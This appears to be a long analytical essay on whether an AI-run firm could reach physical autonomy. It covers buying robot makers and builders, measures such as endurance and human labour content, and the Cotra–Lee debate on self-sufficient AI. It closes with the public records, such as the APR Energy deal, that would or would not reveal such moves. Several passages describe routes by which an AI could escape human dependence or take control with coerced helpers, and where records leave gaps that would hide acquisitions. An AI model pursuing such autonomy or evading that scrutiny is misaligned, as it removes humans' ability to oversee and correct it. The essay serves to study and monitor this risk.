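A made-up economy with two products shows how the method works. Suppose a machine takes a year to assemble a new machine from two tonnes of steel, and a quarter of a year to make each tonne. Each new machine then takes 1.5 machine-years of work. With 300 machines, 200 can assemble machines while 100 make steel, so the economy gains 200 machines in the first year. If nothing wears out, the number of machines doubles in about 16 months. But if every machine needed a human operator and there were only 400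 operators, growth would stop at 400 machines.

Binder removes the operators and finds that an economy with 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly matter. Reaching that rate would take longer because the automated factories do not exist yet. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years.

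The weakest assumption is that robots could do every job in these industries. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That works if the remaining task is easy to separate from the rest, but a few unautomated tasks can also slow down the automated ones. When Vulcan's arm cannot reach a product, for example, the whole shelf may have to travel to a person, which can cause congestion among the other robots.

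Laws and the kind of local opposition that gas plants already face could also slow growth. Binder thinks no country could hold out for long, because the ones that allowed robots would become much richer. He treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years. That may be small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but it is long enough to determine whether a firm should buy a robot maker this year.

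The start of such a boom matters more for ownership than its eventual speed. Binder predicts that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A firm facing the resulting shortage would have good reason to secure both. But the owners of robot makers would know this too and raise the asking prices for their companies. The best time to buy would be before those owners expected the boom, so a profit-seeking AI that believed Binder might buy robot makers early, at prices that looked too high to everyone else.

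### Why builders hire other builders

A company that wants a data centre usually hires a general contractor, which takes responsibility for the whole project. The contractor hires subcontractors for each trade, such as steelwork, wiring and cooling. The company rarely employs the tradespeople itself because it rarely needs them for long.

For example, say a campus needs 400 electricians for eight months, and the company builds one campus every two years. If the company employed the electricians permanently at $120,000 a year each, they would be busy a third of the time, so each year of actual work would cost $360,000. A subcontractor that kept them busy 90% of the time by moving them between customers would pay $133,000 for the same work, and would charge the company $153,000 after adding a 15% profit. Employing them makes sense only if the company always has another campus under way nearby.

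In *The Quasifirm in the Construction Industry*, however, Robert Eccles (1981) found that homebuilders in Massachusetts tended to keep the same subcontractors for years and seldom asked others to bid. He called a builder and its regular subcontractors a "quasifirm". The crews get steady work, and the builder gets crews that know its methods without having to pay them when there is no work.

Later research suggests why this works. Ricard Gil and Justin Marion (2013) studied bids for highway work in California. Contractors that had worked with their subcontractors before made lower bids, but only where they could expect more work in the future. Patrick Bajari, Robert McMillan and Steven Tadelis (2009) found that private owners in Northern California negotiated almost half of their non-residential building contracts instead of auctioning them. Auctions work badly for complicated buildings because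 the design will change and the owner wants the contractor's advice early.

Hold-up is still possible once work has begun, because replacing a contractor halfway through causes long delays. The 300-megawatt data centre could lose $8 million in revenue for every day it opened late, and few contractors could afford penalties of that size. Owners protect themselves by holding back part of each payment, requiring insurance and offering good contractors the next project. Companies that build often can offer the most future work, so they have the least need to own a builder, even though they could best afford one.

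### Katerra

The American company Katerra tried to replace this system. Founded in 2015, it set out to design buildings, make the parts in its own factories and assemble them with its own crews. It bought architects and contractors, made timber panels and sold its own taps and light fittings. Investors put in about $2 billion, much of it from SoftBank's Vision Fund. Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

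Factories need steady orders, but demand for construction rises and falls. Fixed costs of $50 million a year come to $10,000 per apartment if a factory supplies 5,000 apartments that year, but $25,000 if it supplies 2,000. A builder that doesn't own a factory can order fewer panels when demand drops. Katerra also had to fit its products to many customers' buildings and to different local rules, and its projects ran late and over budget. The pandemic and the collapse of Greensill, one of its lenders, made these problems worse.

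Katerra's failure is only one case, and its managers expanded in many directions at once, so a more patient company might have survived. Katerra was also a builder that took over its own suppliers. A data-centre company that took over its builder would have an easier task, since it could build the same design repeatedly for itself.

### How data-centre owners build

AI companies have taken over some of a contractor's work without buying many contractors. Owners commonly order generators, electrical switchgear and cooling machines themselves, often long before construction begins, and hire contractors to install them. This secures the scarcest equipment, but the contractors still employ the workers. Anthropic did something similar with OnePWR's generator orders.

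Even the largest owners hire established firms for construction labour. Meta chose three contractors, Turner, DPR and Mortenson, to build its Louisiana campus together. OpenAI is further from owning its builders, since it leaves construction in Texas to its partners' developers. One of these developers, Crusoe, expanded into equipment by buying the electrical manufacturer Easter-Owens in 2022. Building electrical rooms in a factory moves some of the wiring work from the site to a plant with permanent staff, where a firm can more easily bring it in-house.

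Google's purchase of Intersect comes closest to buying a builder. But Intersect is a developer, so Google can still hire other firms' crews to do the building.

### Which would an AI-run firm absorb first?

| Condition | Robot maker | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to one buyer | Software, spare parts and data suit particular machines | Crews can move on, but replacing them mid-project is costly |
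| How steady the need is | Daily use and repair | Busy months between long gaps, unless the firm always builds |
| Whose effort matters | Both the maker's engineers and the user with the data | Mostly the crews and their supervisors |
| What is scarce | Reliable hands and other precise parts | Skilled workers such as electricians |
| Efficient size | Probably tens of thousands of robots a year | Often a local firm |
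| What a buyer gets | Designs, tools and repair knowledge, plus staff | Contracts and equipment, plus workers who can leave |

An AI-run firm would have reason to buy a robot maker first, provided that it uses very large numbers of robots or is willing to sell them to others. Even then, it would have most reason to own the design, software and repair work, and to keep buying motors and gears from specialists. A firm with a few data centres would do better to buy standard robots. This judgement is based on theory and on companies run by people, because no AI manager has yet had to make this choice.

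Whether an AI-run firm would own its builders depends on how far automation has gone. While AI directs human workers, the firm could do much of the general contractor's job itself, such as scheduling, ordering and checking the work, and hire the trades directly for each project, without buying a contractor. It would have no more reason than before to keep electricians on staff, because they would still be idle between projects.

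That changes once robots can do most of the work on a building site. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years costs $10,000 a year, so leaving it idle two thirds of the time wastes about $6,700 a year. Leaving an electrician idle for that long wastes $80,000. The firm could then afford to keep its own construction fleet between projects and ship it wherever it was needed. But rental companies could offer the same robots cheaply, so a profit-seeking firm that built only every few years would probably still rent. A firm that built constantly, or wanted to be able to build without anyone's permission, would have good reason to own its fleet.

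## When would owning suppliers amount to physical autonomy?

Even a firm that owned its power plant, robot maker and construction fleet might have little physical autonomy. Its autonomy depends on what would happen if other people stopped cooperating, which a list of its assets does not show.

### Turbines that their owner could not service

Unipro, a Russian electricity company, owns five power plants with a total capacity of about 11.3 gigawatts. General Electric serviced some of their gas turbines until June 2023, when it stopped because of new American sanctions. Flin (2023) reported that the sanctions also restricted original spare parts and access to technical drawings, and affected Russian plants with a combined capacity of 5 gigawatts. Unipro still owned the turbines but no longer had General Electric's expertise to maintain them.

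It responded by moving one step further back in its supply chain, into repair. According to Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023*, the company set up its own repair centre and arranged for Russian factories to make parts it used to import. At the end of 2023 the centre's specialists assessed turbines on their own for the first time, and cleared them to run until the next full inspection. By January 2026 a service company owned by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear group, said it had completely replaced General Electric's and Siemens's maintenance, as www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (2026) reported.

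The owners had time to do this because a gas turbine keeps running for a time after its maker leaves. From 2022, Russian owners could ask the grid operator to switch on their foreign turbines last, to reduce wear, in return for a lower payment. The scheme lapsed in January 2025 because few owners wanted it, according to Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025).

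Legal ownership does not guarantee control. The German company Uniper owns 83.73% of Unipro but said it had effectively had no say in running the business since the end of 2022. A Russian state agency has managed Uniper's shares in Unipro since April 2023.

Buyers elsewhere usually agree from the start to depend on the turbine's maker. In 2025 the American power company Oglethorpe ordered two large gas turbines along with twenty years of the maker's services and parts (GE Vernova, 2025). An AI-run firm that bought such a plant would normally take over its service contract too.

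### Directing people and machines that the firm does not own

An AI can also control physical work without owning anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated management systems hire people through gig-work platforms and send instructions to their phones, such as which boxes to move and which route to take. The firm in the scenario owns neither the phones nor a staffing agency, and it could rent the warehouse.

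This kind of control makes a firm less dependent on particular people. If an AI can talk an untrained person through a repair, the firm can hire almost anyone to do it instead of the one technician who knows the machine. But the firm still needs people who are willing to do the work. A firm that directs 500 gig workers would stop operating if all of them refused, just as a firm with 500 employees would.

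Rented machines are a different case because they cannot refuse to work. If the firm's own robots maintain the machines, the machines will keep working until the lessor sends somebody to collect them, as it has a legal right to do.

### The share of an input that the firm supplies itself

Three measures together are a better guide to physical autonomy than ownership is. The simplest is the internal share, the amount of an input the firm makes for itself divided by the amount it uses. If the 300-megawatt data centre uses 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year and gets 2.1 million from its own plant, its internal share of electricity is about 80%.

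The divisor has to be the amount the firm uses. Dividing by the supplier's output would give a large supplier a low score even if it met all its owner's needs.

A firm with a high internal share of one input can still depend completely on outside suppliers for what it needs to make that input. If the firm's power plant burns gas from a pipeline, its internal share of gas is zero, and it loses its 80% of electricity when the gas stops. Averaging internal shares over many inputs hides this dependence even more. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A chipmaker that produced 490 of the 500 itself would have an internal share of 98% by number, but running out of any one of the other ten could halt its output.

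A cheap input can be as hard to do without as an expensive one, so weighting the inputs by cost doesn't help. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost but is refined almost entirely in one country.

### How long the firm could run alone

Another measure is endurance, the time the firm could keep running if all outside deliveries stopped. Carmakers already use something similar. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a model built for Ford, which had up to ten tiers of suppliers between it and its raw materials. The model's "time to survive" is the longest Ford could operate without loss after one supplier's site failed, and its "time to recover" is how long that site would take to return to normal. The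 failure hurts Ford only if the time to recover is longer than the time to survive.

The model removes one site at a time and calculates the best response, including moving stocks and switching to other suppliers. Many suppliers had survival times of less than a week. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could each fail without Ford losing any sales, while the failure of any one of 408 others would have had a very large effect. Some of the worst exposures were in parts on which Ford spent little.

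For a firm that loses all its suppliers at once, a rough calculation is enough. If it holds a stock *S* of some input, uses *u* a day and makes *m* a day itself, the input lasts

*T* = *S* / (*u* − *m*)

days, or indefinitely if *m* is at least as large as *u*. The firm's endurance is the smallest *T* among the inputs it cannot do without.

Data centres score badly on this measure because their backup generators may have little fuel stored. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, asks for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, according to Mission Critical. The U.S. Army used to plan for power cuts of two or three days, and now requires its critical missions to have 14 days of energy and water. Storing even 14 days of diesel would be difficult for a 300-megawatt data centre. At about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, it would burn 1.8 million litres a day, so a month's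 supply would fill some 1,500 road tankers.

A firm with solar panels and batteries would be limited by spare parts or people instead of fuel. Its endurance is worth calculating twice, first assuming that employees keep working and then treating their labor as an outside supply that could stop, because the results can differ greatly. A firm with large stocks might last 200 days if its staff stayed and three days if they walked out. The second figure matters more for physical autonomy, because employees can refuse to work no matter who owns the plant.

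Buying a supplier does not in itself change how long the firm could keep running without outside supplies. A chemical works with a week's stock of raw materials still has a week's stock after it is sold. But the new owner can order it to hold more stock, or to supply the owner's factories first.

### Total human labour content

Unlike either of those measures, total human labour content shows how much human work goes into the things a firm uses. It counts all the human hours needed to make one unit of a product, including hours worked at suppliers and at their suppliers. Economists can calculate it with input-output algebra, which describes an economy by what is used up in making each product.

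Call the total labour content of product *j* *v*ⱼ. Part of it is the *l*ⱼ hours that people work directly on each unit. The rest is in the inputs. If a unit of product *j* uses up *a*ᵢⱼ units of input *i*, and each of those contains *v*ᵢ hours, that input adds *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ hours. Adding up over all the inputs gives

*v*ⱼ = *l*ⱼ + Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ

There is one such equation for each product. To write them all at once, let *v* be the row of all the total labour contents, *l* the row of direct hours, and *A* the table of input needs, in which column *j* lists what one unit of product *j* uses up. Then

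*v* = *l* + *vA*

*v*(*I* − *A*) = *l*

*v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1, and the superscript −1 means the inverse, which works like division. The inverse equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on, so it counts the work on the product itself, on its inputs, on the inputs to those inputs, and so on. The sum is finite as long as the economy can produce more than it uses up.

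An economy with only two products shows how large the hidden part can be.

| What one unit takes | Computing | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours worked directly | 0.02 | 1 |
| Units of computing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Units of equipment | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The top row is *l* and the two rows below it are *A*. If *c* is the total labour in a unit of computing and *e* the total in a unit of equipment, then

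*c* = 0.02 + 0.3*e*

*e* = 1 + 0.1*c* + 0.2*e*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.77*e* = 1.002, so *e* is about 1.30 hours and *c* is about 0.41 hours, roughly twenty times the 0.02 hours that people work in the data centre. An observer who counted only the data centre's staff would think the firm had almost finished automating.

The table shows what happens to the 0.41 hours when the firm does different things.

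| Change | Human hours per unit of computing | Hours worked outside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.390 |
| The firm buys the equipment maker | 0.410 | 0 |
| Robots replace everyone in the data centre | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Robots halve the direct human hours in equipment making | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| The same, but each unit of equipment then takes 0.3 units of equipment | 0.245 | 0.224 |

Buying the equipment maker brings 0.39 hours of work inside the firm but doesn't eliminate any of it, because the same people do the same work for a new employer. The purchase would help only if the firm then automated that work faster than the old owner would have, which is why Cotra thinks AI companies might integrate. The last row accounts for the work of making the robots, which are also equipment.

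Labour content has flaws too. It counts an hour from a chip engineer the same as an hour from a porter, though the porter is much easier to replace. It is also hard to measure, because the government tables that Binder used cover whole industries. They could give a national average but not the figure for one firm's suppliers, which limits the use of labour content as a warning sign.

### Cotra's definition

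Total labour content is zero only if people do no work on computing or on anything that goes into it, however indirectly. This is roughly what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and physical infrastructure that would let the AIs keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips the AIs run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything.

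Her definition requires the AIs to multiply as well as survive. At first they might do this by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. In the formula for endurance, *m* would have to be larger than *u* for everything they needed.

Whether AIs are self-sufficient also depends on what people have handed over to them, not just on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations with robots but people still ran them, the AIs would not be self-sufficient, because the grid might fail before they got robots into place. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

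People disagree about how much of the economy such a system would have to contain. *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automated mines and factories could form a nearly closed loop and grow almost without human labour, while trading for the few things they could not make, such as semiconductors. One reader replied that almost every product is within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-contained industrial zone in the Australian outback would need to match the economy of a large country. The post's author answered that the zone could be far smaller than today's manufacturing sector, most of which serves consumers.

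Both sides accept that firms would bring some inputs in-house much later than others. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts the same for machines in space, which would rely on Earth for complex manufactured goods long after they could supply their own bulk materials. An AI-run firm that had automated everything except chipmaking could run for years on the chips it had, but it couldn't grow.

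### Cotra and Lee on robots

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's date is far too early. When the two debated it in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Most of the gap between his forecast and Cotra's comes from disagreements about robots, expertise and how many people would still have work to do.

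Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

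Lee considers repair even more important. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would never pay for itself. His example is the small wheeled robots that the company Starship uses to deliver lunches. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, but they are still not everywhere, perhaps because they take too much human labour to maintain.

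Repair matters so much to this dispute because it could require many workers or few. A million robots that each needed eight hours of human repair a week would keep about 200,000 people busy full time. If each needed eight hours a year, about 4,000 people could do the work. Robots that repaired one another would reduce both figures, but they would need dexterous hands.

Cotra asked whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but didn't think improvements in reliability are. Suppose production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, and none of them break. There would be about 10 million robots after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Cotra talks of an AI population that needs millions of bodies,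 whereas Lee talks of 100 million or a billion robots, so they would expect different dates even with the same growth rate.

Lee also doubts that firms will want robots that can do everything. For most jobs, a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply if a person brings it the parts. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. In the two-product economy, cutting all the direct hours by 99% would reduce the labour content of computing from 0.41 hours to 0.0041. But if output grew a hundredfold, the economy would need as many people as before.

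Cotra thinks AI might also avoid the problem altogether by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

### What only the workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AIs that took over the factories could face the same difficulty.

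Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this knowledge before it was lost, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. She added that more capable AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee questioned how profitable the automation would be. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people for when something breaks, so removing them might save wages without making many more chips. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, pointed out that a lack of trained people is one reason it is hard to build new factories in America. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but saw the difficulty of building them as a sign of how hard the knowledge is to move.

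The Russian turbine repairs give some support to Cotra's second reply. If Rosatom's account is right, technicians who had lost access to the maker's drawings and databases learned to do the maker's repair work in about two and a half years. But they were people supported by an industrial economy, and turbines are much simpler than chip factories. The turbines they learned on also had years of life left.

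### Thousands of people or millions?

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled jobs directed by an AI. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if enough people were willing, but he doubts they would be.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many humans an AI population with millions of robots would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that only thousands would be needed, to handle the odd tasks left over. Lee first said tens of millions, and later said he could not tell whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He expects a larger number than Cotra because the leftover tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile and cannot spend the rest of the day repairing cables in another country.

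Labour content has to include the hours workers spend waiting. Suppose 100,000 mines, substations and factories each need one person on hand at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs just over four people working 40-hour weeks, and all the sites together need about 420,000. Each person might do only a few minutes of real work a day. Counting only those minutes would make Cotra's figure of thousands of people look closer than it is.

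Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map every stage of AI production, count the people each one needs, and track the number over time. Without such a map, both sides must rely mostly on intuition about how large the number is and how fast it could fall.

### Which weaker milestones change bargaining power?

An AI-run firm could become much harder to refuse long before it was self-sufficient. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the general principle that the more patient side gets the better deal. A firm with large stockpiles loses less during a dispute, so it can wait longer.

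The 300-megawatt data centre loses about $8 million for each day without power. The table shows the most its operator would pay a supplier to avoid a cut-off, depending on how long the centre's stocks would last and how long it would take to find another supplier.

| Endurance | New supplier in 20 days | New supplier in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | $720 million |
| 30 days | Nothing | $480 million |
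| 90 days | Nothing | Nothing |

A firm that can outlast a cut-off for a month is therefore free of any supplier it can replace within a month, and its other suppliers have less leverage over it. A government determined to stop the firm could keep up a blockade for longer than that, so the month would mainly give the firm time to negotiate, find another route or appeal to customers who depended on it.

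British coal in the 1980s shows how much endurance can matter when ownership stays the same. The state had owned the mines since 1947, but this did not protect the government from the miners, whose coal produced over 80% of the country's electricity. In February 1981, the government faced a strike over pit closures with stocks that would not have lasted long, and it gave way within a week, according to *A War of Position?* (Vinen, 2019). Ministers then built up stocks, at first to deter a strike rather than because they expected to win one.

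The coal's location mattered as much as its quantity. History Today's *How the Miners’ Strike Was Lost* explains that the government paid to move surplus coal to the power stations from the mines, where it would have been out of reach during a strike. Hansard's *coal stocks* records an energy minister telling Parliament in April 1984, a month into the next national strike, that the power stations had enough coal for about six months. The stations could also burn oil. Jones's *cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat* found that officials had spoken a year earlier of nearly reaching "indefinite endurance". The miners went back after almost a year without getting what they wanted, and the government never had to restrict electricity. History Today adds that the government was lucky to avoid defeat, so the stocks alone may not have decided the outcome.

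A firm's bargaining power also depends on how many people it needs and how easily it could replace them. A thousand specialists could hold up an AI-run firm much as the union in Klein and colleagues' example could hold up the peach farmer. If an AI could guide anyone through the work, no single worker would have that power, though a general refusal would still stop the firm. Cotra sees a further danger once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI that wanted to take control could then do so with a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

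The ability to recover from a breakdown may matter as much as the ability to keep operating through a dispute. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that multiply and compete, and that can use some of their resources to help people. Copies of one system share software and computers, so a single fault can disable many at once, and people then decide which to restore. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpful systems can spread even though they grow more slowly in normal times.

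In the model, this advantage disappears once AI systems can restore themselves well enough compared with what people can offer, even if people always know which systems have been helpful. It can also shrink without new technology, as more AI systems share a limited amount of human help. The theory is about populations of AI systems, and nobody has tested it on firms. If it applies to them, a firm that could restart its own data centres after a shared failure would have one less reason to stay useful to people, even while it still bought its chips, fuel and most of its spare parts from them.

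## Which public records would show it?

In May 2026 American merger authorities cleared Elon Musk to buy APR Energy, a Florida company that rents out gas turbines on trailers. Neither Musk nor APR announced the deal. It became public over the following weeks through two official records. One named Musk but gave no price. A clue to the price appeared in the other, which didn't name a buyer.

### How the APR Energy deal came to light

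Anyone planning a large takeover in the United States has to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. On 14 May the agencies ended the wait early for transaction 20261350. The FTC's website listed Musk as the acquiring party, CF APR Super Holdings LLC as the acquired party, and New APR Energy LLC as the acquired entity. The Jacksonville broadcaster WOKV later reported these names.

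The other record came from Duos Technologies, a listed company that managed APR's turbines and owned a non-voting 5% stake in the business. On 28 May, Duos reported that New APR had sold its assets two days earlier to an unnamed third party. Basch (2026) covered the sale in the Jacksonville Daily Record on 4 June, in *Duos Technologies says APR Energy sold*, but the buyer was still unknown. On 23 June, Basch (2026), in *FTC filing identifies Elon Musk as buyer of Jacksonville business*, connected the sale to the FTC's notice.

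The Federal Register, the government's official journal, listed the notice on 7 July, 54 days after the agencies had cleared the deal (Federal Register index, 2026). National technology sites followed in mid-July with articles such as *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Washenko and Morales, 2026).

No public record gave the price. Duos received about $50.4 million for its 5%, which implies a total price of about $1.01 billion. Chowdhry (2026), in *Duos Technologies Receives $50.4 Million From Sale Of New APR Energy Assets*, adds that another $9.9 million of Duos's share stayed in escrow to cover claims the buyer might make. If Duos receives all of it, the implied total is about $1.21 billion. Both totals are rough because Duos reported what it received after deductions.

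### What the notice left open

Latitude Media's *What to know about Elon Musk's billion dollar turbine deal* points out that the FTC's notice named Musk and none of his companies. The notice doesn't establish that the deal was a personal acquisition, which is how Keel Infrastructure's *Musk Becomes an IPP* (2026), an industry briefing, describes it. American merger rules attribute a purchase to the buyer's "ultimate parent", the person or entity at the top of the chain of control, so the FTC would still have listed Musk if a company he controls had bought APR.

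Another notice, from April 2026, lists Tesla under its own name in a transaction with "Elon R. Musk" (Federal Register, 2026), so the FTC apparently treats Tesla as separate from him. The buyer of APR was therefore Musk himself or a company he controls, possibly SpaceX but probably not Tesla.

SpaceX has acquired a supplier if it owns APR itself, but if Musk holds APR separately, SpaceX may only be renting turbines from another business he owns.

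The evidence about who will use the turbines is circumstantial. According to Latitude Media, APR advertises on its website that it supplied 375 megawatts to the largest AI training system in the United States, and SpaceX had committed more than $2.8 billion to gas turbines earlier in the year. An FTC spokesperson told Basch that the agency discloses nothing further about these applications, and APR and the seller, Fortress Investment Group, would not comment. Keel Infrastructure noted at the end of June that nobody had confirmed which of Musk's businesses would hold the turbines, or whether other customers could still rent them.

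### The main American sources

Merger and securities records revealed APR's new owner. Other records cover machines and buildings. The table lists the main rules and their gaps.

| Record | Who has to report | Usual delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Buyer and seller, for many deals above $133.9 million (the 2026 threshold) | Days or weeks, if the public hears at all | The FTC routinely publishes only deals it clears early |
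| Company report on a purchase | Listed companies, if the purchase exceeds 10% of their total assets | Four business days | Private firms, and deals that are small for the buyer |
| Stake in a listed company | Holders of more than 5% | Five business days for active investors | Suppliers that are not listed |
| Federal ownership register | Foreign companies registered to do business in a state | 30 days | Not public, and American companies are exempt |
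| Generator survey | Plants of at least 1 megawatt with a grid connection | One or two months for the basic list, most of a year for full details | Plants with no grid connection |
| Air permit | Plants that could emit more than state or federal limits | Usually public before construction | Machines that officials class as temporary |
| Grid connection queue | Power plants that want to connect | Often updated monthly | Names withheld, and few requests from electricity users |
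| Building permit | Almost anyone doing substantial building work | Usually public before work starts | Thousands of separate local offices |
| Import record | Carriers bringing goods by sea | Days or weeks | Goods that come by air or land, or from American factories |
| Job advertisement | Nobody | None | Work done by contractors |

### Mergers, companies and owners

The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* listed 37 transactions for May 2026, one line each. The antitrust agencies have lately received about 2,000 deal notifications a year, or roughly 170 a month, so most notified deals never appear on such a list. They become public only if a company announces them, they appear in another record, or the government goes to court.

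The agencies learn more than the public does, because companies must submit certain documents that they prepared for their executives when considering the deal. The law keeps these documents confidential. A longer form introduced in February 2025 also required companies to explain why they wanted the deal and whether one side supplied the other, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026) reports that the agencies went back to the old form, paused their appeal and hoped to propose new rules by the end of 2026. The answers on the longer form were never public either, so the court's decision mainly reduced what the government knows.

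Under securities rules, whether a company must report a deal depends on how large the deal is for that company. The APR sale brought Duos almost twice its 2025 revenue of $27 million, so Duos had good reason to tell its investors. The same deal could be minor for the buyer. The threshold for a separate report is 10% of the buyer's total assets. For SpaceX, that must be more than $5.1 billion, because SpaceX (2026) reported $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. A company of that size could buy five businesses like APR, one at a time, without reaching the threshold on any of them. It might have to report one for another reason, and the spending would enter its accounts, but perhaps only as part of a larger figure. SpaceX was in any case still private when the APR deal closed.

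Even a listed company may disclose an acquisition without the most useful detail, the name of the company it is buying. According to an Electrek headline and summary, Tesla used one sentence of a quarterly report to disclose a $2 billion agreement to buy an AI hardware company that it did not name.

Dealings between a company and its insiders get closer attention because insiders might use them to enrich themselves. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, it had to disclose its transactions with Musk's other businesses. Electrek's *SpaceX's xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks* found xAI's purchases of Tesla's large batteries in that disclosure: $191 million in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $269 million in April 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) found lease payments from xAI to a private company of Musk's and construction work by his tunnelling business.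 If Musk holds APR separately and SpaceX rents its turbines, the payments should appear in similar disclosures. An AI-run firm whose owner also owned its suppliers would face the same rule only if the firm was listed.

The United States has no public register of who owns private companies. State registers record that a company exists and who receives its legal mail, but many do not record who owns it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that would have made most small companies name the people who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there now have to report. Even the full register would have been of limited use to outsiders, because it was meant for law enforcement, banks and some other authorised users, and it exempted large companies with American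 offices and staff.

### Machines and buildings

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, surveys American power plants every year and publishes each generator's location, fuel, capacity and owner. It also updates a shorter list monthly, which includes planned generators. This is probably the best single source on ordinary power stations. But the survey's instructions have covered only plants that connect to the grid, and many of the gas plants being built beside data centres do not, so the survey is most likely to miss the plants that make their owners independent of the grid.

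Air permits fill part of this gap, because a gas turbine pollutes whether or not it is connected to the grid. An application usually lists the number of machines, their make and fuel, and the most they could emit. For larger plants, regulators must publish a draft permit and invite comments, so outsiders may learn of a plant a year or more before it runs. But a search for a firm's name could miss applications filed by its affiliates. MZX Tech LLC, an affiliate of xAI, applied for the 41 turbines at Southaven. Permits also limit a plant's emissions but don't show how much it runs.

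Permits are an unreliable record of turbines that arrive on trucks. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial thermal images that indicated 35 turbines at xAI's first Memphis site, where the company had applied for a permit for 15. Local officials had regarded the turbines as temporary and said they needed no permit for up to a year. The group disputed this, and the argument over such turbines has continued elsewhere. APR's whole business is machines of this kind. It says they can start producing power within 30 days, so a fleet could be running before a normal permit process finished.

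Grid queues list power plants waiting to connect, with their size, fuel and county. Under federal rules, the applicant's identity is generally left off the published list until it signs a connection agreement. Utilities seldom publish individual requests from customers seeking power, and may release only a total, such as the 35 gigawatts requested in AEP Ohio's area. Because so many requests are speculative, a queue is also a poor guide to what anyone will build.

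Building permits are detailed but scattered. In January 2026, four months before the sale, the city of Jacksonville gave APR a permit to fit out a new headquarters. An observer who found it would have learned that APR was moving offices, but not that the company was about to be sold. A permit for a warehouse also rarely shows whether the owner will sell the robots inside or use them.

Customs data could help show when a firm is importing robot parts. Ships entering American ports carry cargo lists, and data companies sell searchable versions that give the sender, the recipient, the weight and a short description. If a firm began importing thousands of robot motors, the shipments might be visible within weeks. But the recipient is often a freight company, some importers have their names withheld, and a description such as "machine parts" could cover many kinds of goods. Goods from an American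 factory leave no such record, so a firm that bought an American motor maker and stopped importing motors could disappear from the data.

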